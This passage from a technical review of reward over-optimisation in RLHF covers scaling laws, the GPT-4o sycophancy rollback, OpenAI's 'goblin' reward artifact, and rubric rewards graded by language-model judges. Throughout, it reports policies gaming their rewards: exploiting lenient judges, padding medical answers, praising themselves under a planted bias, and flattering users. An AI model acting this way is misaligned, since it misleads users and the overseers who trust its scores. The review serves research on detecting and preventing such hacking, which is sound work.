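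Translations from German into English became repetitive for a similar reason. The reward was BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, few of which were long or repetitive. Translations of long source texts had an average BLEURT score of 42.7 when over 40% of their three-word runs were repeats, and about the same score, 42.3, when under 20% were. Translations of these texts grew more repetitive during training, even with a strong KL penalty.

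### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a policy trains against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised outputs against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

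The gold score rose at first and later fell. Its gain $R$ followed one formula when the proxy picked the best of $n$ outputs, and another when the policy trained by reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises and $\beta$ measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each formula has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

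Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$, and the gain falls back to zero where $\log d=\alpha/\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.3$, the gain peaks at 0.82 when the KL divergence is 7.4, returns to zero at a divergence of 55, and is negative after that.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

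Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of any proxy gain that is real is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half the gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score. With noise of this kind, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better across the range of lengths in that data, but not at the much greater lengths that training can reach.

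Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. In one test, training a proxy four times on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

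### What later work changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

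Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case where the true scores of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed. They prove that the average gain in true score can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

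where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of the true scores and $p$ the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the useful distance requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000.

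Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with $M$ comparisons labelled by a gold model, varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score they could reach rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Under either form, each further gain requires far more data. They selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs testing in training.

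Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model over $k$ equal stages would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation generally decreased, but the gains shrank after three rounds and some remained after four. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting each round from the supervised model was safer but left less room for improvement.

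Another remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) reports that this always reduced over-optimisation in its reinforcement learning experiments, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. But if all the reward models learn from the same mislabelled examples, even the lowest score may be too high.

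### Holding each score at a useful level

When a reward combines several scores, each may stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by having GPT-2, a small language model, write the next line of a conversation. One score, METEOR, measured how similar the generated line was to the real one. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking or informing. Instead of human ratings, the researchers used an average of several held-out metrics of wording and diversity.

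Training on either score alone first raised the held-out average and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the score at this turning point the proxy point. They also estimated the held-out average for combinations of the two scores. The estimate was highest at a pair of values different from the two separate proxy points. They attribute this difference to the correlation between the scores.

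For example, suppose a summary's scores for coverage and detail both rise with its length. Training on either score alone might be useful until it reaches 0.8, but reaching 0.8 on both might require summaries that are far too long. The best targets for training on both together would then be lower than 0.8.

Of Moskovitz and colleagues' methods, the most successful at the end of training keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting model while holding each score at its joint target. The weight on a score rises when the score is below target and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

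This method achieved a higher held-out average than ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets set 10% too high or too low gave worse results, as did the proxy points from separate training.

The method needs a measure of true quality to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find them, though they also developed a version that searches for them during a single run. Their measure of true quality was a set of automatic metrics, so the experiment does not show that people would prefer the results.

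### A thumbs-up signal and a flattering chatbot

Experiments with a gold model assume that the labels express what people really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labels may not, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Users who rate a chatbot's answers can similarly approve one that pleases but does not help them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. An update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

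OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Adding a second reward can reverse a choice even if the original reward model stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.6 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, the honest answer's lead of 0.18 from the main reward is outweighed by its deficit of 0.20 from user ratings. The flattering answer therefore scores 0.02 higher overall, although the main reward still ranks the two correctly.

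OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. These trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were a poor check on a model that had trained on the same kind of rating. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation before launch tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

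### How goblins spread

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase did not look alarming at first, but it grew with later models.

The words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a playful "Nerdy" personality. These responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

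OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not explain where this preference came from, but creature metaphors may have appeared alongside playful writing in whatever shaped the reward, as ellipses appeared alongside correct translations.

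The habit also spread beyond the nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training the words became more common without those instructions by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised training. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common and later supervised training on the model's own outputs reinforces them. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become more common.

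OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than its predecessor, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding tool.

The word "goblin" can be charming in one answer, so a person judging that answer alone might reasonably approve. The fault was how often the word appeared across many answers, which a reward that scores each answer separately does not measure.

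### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward do little damage, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by working out which outputs gain probability during training. In the simplest case, the push towards an output equals its current probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the policy's average reward). A good but rare output therefore gets only a weak push.

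Suppose the policy produces the best output, which has a true reward of 1, 1% of the time. It produces a mediocre output, with a true reward of 0.8, 20% of the time, and all other outputs have a true reward of −1. The table shows the push towards each output under the true reward and under a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

| Reward for the mediocre output | Average reward | Push towards the best | Push towards the mediocre |
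|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | −0.62 | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| −1 (wrong) | −0.98 | 0.020 | −0.004 |

With the correct reward, training pushes about 18 times harder towards the mediocre output than towards the best one. As the mediocre output takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, so the best output has only a small advantage, and its probability is tiny. With the wrong reward, only the best output gains probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the correct reward can delay success arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The delay may not occur if the two outputs are similar, because training on one also helps the other.

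An error that scores an output below the policy's average is usually harmless, because training then makes that output less likely. The exception is the best output, which needs a high score. Errors about outputs that the policy rarely writes also have little effect, but this guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. In the Sudoku experiment, only 0.1% of the correct completions ended in 7, yet the policy came to favour that ending.

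The analysis also affects when to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, while giving a point only for following both could teach it both. In other cases, only partial credit worked. The same choice arises with a rubric that awards points for each criterion.

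A reward model's accuracy alone predicts poorly how well a policy will train on it, because errors differ in their effects. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between accuracy and improvement in the gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when they ignored ranking errors among outputs that scored below the policy's average, but the relationship was still weak.

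Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch in judges that compare two stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a gold judge more often than judges that answered at once, at every model size tested. But when used to train story-writing policies, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

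When the training judge and the policy each had four billion parameters, the policy trained with a judge that answered immediately reached a peak chess-style rating of 961 from the gold judge. The policy trained with the specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By then, the policy trained with a reasoning judge that had no special training was rated 542. Earlier versions of the trained reasoning judge sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate versions.

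The comparison does not show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold judge also answered at once, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that appeared to do better. A smaller test with another judge was inconclusive.

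## Using written rubrics graded by a language model

A written rubric lets people read and correct the grading standards before training starts, even for medical advice and other open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. A judge that only picks the better of two responses doesn't have to state its standards.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the method to about 40,000 questions in medicine and science:

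1. For each question, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The policy, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, writes 16 answers.
3. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward, and GRPO compares the 16 rewards.

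$$r(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earned the points for a pitfall by avoiding it.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. An answer that recommended all 780 units, about five times the reference dose, would fail the criteria on the dose, on partial correction and on the risk of overcorrection. It could still earn 1.0 for using the formula, 0.7 for using the patient's data and 0.3 for interpreting the test result. The rubric's weights add up to 5.3, so the reward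 would be 2.0/5.3, or 0.38.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on 1-to-10 ratings the judge gave without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher.

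The HealthBench figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test. Part of the gain came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, a policy scored 23.9% when its judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% when the judge had only the reference answer, 32.0% when it had a rubric written without the reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on the reference answer.

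The choice of weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses rubrics to choose between pairs of finished answers, then trains the policy on those choices with a direct alignment method. To write a checklist, a language model reads several answers of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. A judge scores an answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 scores per item. If a program can check an item exactly, such as how often a letter occurs, they include the program's verdict in the average.

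Checklists were the only method compared that improved a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on all five benchmarks. They raised the share of FollowBench answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%. But one reward model raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 44.8, while checklists raised it only to 36.2. The results therefore support the paper's title for following detailed instructions, but not for every task.

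In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added one maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct and relevant response in a suitable tone.

In rubric scores, as in other combined scores, a criterion whose graded marks are more spread out affects the total more than its weight suggests. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the judge correctly separates answers that meet a criterion from those that miss it. Pass-or-fail marks avoid the problem but produce many ties.

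### When the judge is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effects of the judge's errors and the rubric's omissions.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judging.

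The table compares each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority before training.

| Judge | Field | Agreement | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Most of each judge's errors were wrongful acceptances, the kind a policy can exploit. To measure this exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues examined, every 25 steps, the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of those criteria that all three panel members rejected.

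With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the policy was learning to get credit for was false. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical judge about as much as the smaller policy did.

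The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which was graded by a separate model. The policy trained with the weak medical judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
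- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can reduce these errors by splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what the answer must say.

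The panel is also an imperfect standard. Its members agreed with medical and science experts' marks about as well as the strong training judge did. Other work also finds large differences between judges. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on met and unmet criteria) from 56% to 85% for 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where guessing would give 50%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that changing the judge changes the trained policy even with the same rubric, and uses several judges together as the reward.

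### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three leading models is expensive to consult throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable those answers would be with and without the rubric:

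$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric, $y$ an answer written with access to the rubric, and $\ell$ the answer's average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is only 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

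A policy that learns to exploit the judge's errors need not keep getting closer to those answers. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training, while the rewards they gave kept rising almost to the end. In each of the four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97.

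In one check on this measure, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 on medical questions with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to only 0.38. The rubric supplies many of the required facts, but the difference also suggests that the policy could already write much of the required content and could not tell which items to include. Such a policy can raise its reward by including everything that might be in the rubric.

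The gap cannot reveal faults in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though graders who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint.

### What the rubric left out

To study the rubric's omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained with the strong judge. When the graders used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The graders also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

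| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This is partial optimisation even with a fairly accurate judge. The choice of training judge still mattered, since overall quality fell more with the weak judge, by more than twice as much in medicine and about five times as much in science.

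Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight was on things to include, such as specific facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was on being correct or avoiding something. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but they can't list all the ways it might mislead or ramble. During training, satisfaction of the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the correctness and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

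Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On any given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met, so the extra errors came mainly from making more claims.

The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once. Their instructions to the graders working without the rubric may also have favoured the original model. These graders were told to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rank a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but other readers might value completeness more.

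### Why a sum pays for easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal and attributes it to how the reward adds up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with four billion and eight billion parameters, three times each, on medical rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer clearly states the need for emergency care. Training never used these criteria, so appropriateness is a held-out quality.

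For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A team that measured only coverage would have concluded that the model had improved. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness came early, from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Answers became about four times as long. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in too many words.

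Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may add as much as a reminder to drink water. The decision requires clinical reasoning that the policy often gets wrong, while the reminder is very easy to add. The policy can therefore raise its average reward most easily by adding reminders, which can more than offset the reward lost to a wrong decision.

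### One small rubric under two rules

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

The library story illustrates the difference. Summary A gives only the main news, accurately. Summary B adds useful background but says that the council voted not to close the library.

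| Group | Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Says the council voted to close the library | 2 | Yes | No |
| Decision | Names the library | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Gives the month | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Background | Gives the expected saving | 1 | No | Yes |
| Background | Reports residents' reactions | 1 | No | Yes |
| Background | Names the nearest other library | 1 | No | Yes |
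| | **Reward from a plain sum** | | **0.57** | **0.71** |
| | **Reward from groups** | | **0.57** | **0.43** |

With a plain sum, the false summary scores five points and the correct one scores four. With groups, the false summary gets none of the four points for the decision, so it scores three points and the correct one scores four.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving. Correcting the false statement in Summary B is worth 2/7 of the total under the plain sum and 4/7 under grouping, because the correction completes the group. If meeting one criterion does not affect the chance of meeting another, making sure of a criterion that the answer would otherwise miss is worth

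$$\frac{\text{weight of its group}}{\text{total weight}}\times P(\text{the answer meets the rest of the group})$$

An easy criterion is therefore worth little while the policy usually fails the hard one beside it.

The group scores are still added together, so points gained in one group can make up for points lost in another. If the background group had five criteria instead of three, Summary B would win under grouping too, by five points to four. One of the real rubrics concerns a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Recognising the emergency is worth 59 of its 233 points, so an answer that misses the emergency could still earn 75% of the reward.

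Very large groups of criteria cause another problem, because few answers meet every criterion in the group. When the researchers put all of each rubric's criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards and so gave the policy no training signal.

A language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on each description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit regardless of the rest of the answer. In the car accident example, the group on recognising the emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. A rubric for a summary could cancel the credit for the decision if the summary contradicts the article.

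### Editing answers before training

The researchers also tested what each reward would encourage before training on it, much as Knox and colleagues recommend for driving rewards. They made small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Plain sum | Groups, original wording | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
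| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase shows how much the reward can change when the meaning stays the same. Compared with that change, the plain sum hardly penalises deleting the key recommendation or adding a needless, risky test. An answer that dropped the recommendation and named one more item would probably gain about six points. Failure clauses penalise the test heavily, but deleting the recommendation still lowers the reward only about as much as naming an item raises it. The table suggests that grouping would help but not fully solve the problem.

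### How much grouping recovered

The next table gives the results of training the smaller model on medical questions.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
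| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Plain sum and a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Groups with failure clauses and the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping with failure clauses raised appropriateness to 36.8, recovering 38% of the loss, and also improved coverage. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Most of the recovery came from grouping alone, which reached 34.9 with the original wording.

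Answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause of the loss. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting no weight, and deducted points for needless tests, but this did not help.

These results weaken, but do not refute, Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubric omits too much. The researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the plain sum, this raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 points gained by grouping the original criteria. Combining the new criterion with groups and failure clauses worked better than either change alone. Omitting criteria and simply summing the scores therefore both seem to cause harm. Because the new criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria, part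 of its benefit may come from resembling the test.

Giving one score for the whole list worked as well as grouping, as in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. But a judge giving an overall score can also consider qualities that the list omits, so addition may not have been the only fault in the plain sum.

A KL penalty helped more with the grouped reward than with the plain sum. With $\beta=0.01$, the grouped reward reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the plain sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. A penalty four times as strong raised the plain sum's appropriateness to 49.3, but its coverage was still only 28.4.

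Supervised learning produced the most appropriate answers. The researchers trained the same model on existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. It reached 66.3 for appropriateness, and its coverage was about the same as with grouping. Hosking and Riedel suggested for question generation that a score that is unsafe to maximise may still be useful for filtering, and this result is consistent with that. However, supervised training lowered the larger model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 42.9% to 31.0%, while the plain sum raised it to 49.8%.

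### Where the harm was smaller

The damage was much smaller outside medicine. The researchers scored answers in four fields on general criteria for appropriateness, such as answering the request first and avoiding repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Field | Plain sum | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
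| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue and writing, two judges working without a rubric both preferred the model trained on the plain sum to the untrained one, almost every time in writing and less consistently in dialogue. The fall in the dialogue score came mostly from repetition and unhelpful extra material, which the judges apparently accepted in exchange for fuller answers. In science, the two judges disagreed. Leaving out ties, one preferred the trained model in 99% of comparisons and the other preferred the untrained model in 90%.

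The kind of criterion explains part of the pattern. Naming an item without discussing it raised the plain-sum reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered it slightly in science. Science criteria often require a derivation, so merely mentioning a term earns no points. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

Grouping does worse than the plain sum when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which tests how much of a research topic an answer covers, the smaller model scored 61.1 with groups and 62.9 with the plain sum.

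### Making false credit harder to get

Grouping still allows a good background section to make up for a wrong decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about images, charts and documents. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and an answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets zero reward. Repetitive loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero. If the decision were an essential criterion in the library rubric, Summary B would get zero reward however much background it contained.

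Yu and colleagues also limit what the judge grades. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number, a time or a position in an image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge handles the remaining criteria. The extracting model is not given the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. Neither it nor the judge is given the image, so neither can work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it.

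They tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. Some of the faulty ones lacked a final answer, and others were adversarial, meaning they were designed to fool the grader. The last two columns show how often the grader gave undeserved credit.

| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
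| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No check by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, so testing only on those would have made the precautions look useless. The faulty answers are the more relevant test because reinforcement learning can make a rare loophole common, as happened with the mislabelled Sudokus.

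Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on three datasets. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training, between 76.4 and 77.4 after training only on checkable final answers, and between 77.7 and 78.2 with the full rubric method. The averages after training are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks. The comparison covers the whole method, so it does not show how much the rule for essential criteria contributed.

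Part of the method would also work for news summaries. A program could check that the month in a summary matches the month in the article, but a judge would still have to decide whether a newcomer could follow the text.

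## Checking for lost quality during training and revising the reward

Even with a strict rubric and a strong judge, developers need to check for lost quality during training, while they can still stop the run or change the reward.

### A checking procedure

1. Before training, choose two or three held-out qualities that the reward might damage, and a fixed set of prompts for measuring them. If the reward favours complete summaries, accuracy and readability are obvious choices.
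2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), have people score these qualities, or a judge that plays no part in the reward.
3. Read some of the latest outputs beside early outputs for the same prompts.
4. Compare outputs of similar length, or estimate which ones people would prefer if the lengths were equal.
5. Decide before training which result will end the run and how to choose the checkpoint to keep.

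The held-out qualities should be specific, because good general results can hide a particular loss, as they did when OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by planting known biases in a judge. In one run, a Qwen model with four billion parameters earned a bonus when its answers praised themselves. Its score on a test of instruction following, the skill it was meant to learn, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

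The policy exploited the planted bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478, so a single early check is not enough. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that compares early and late outputs, and its best version identified when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

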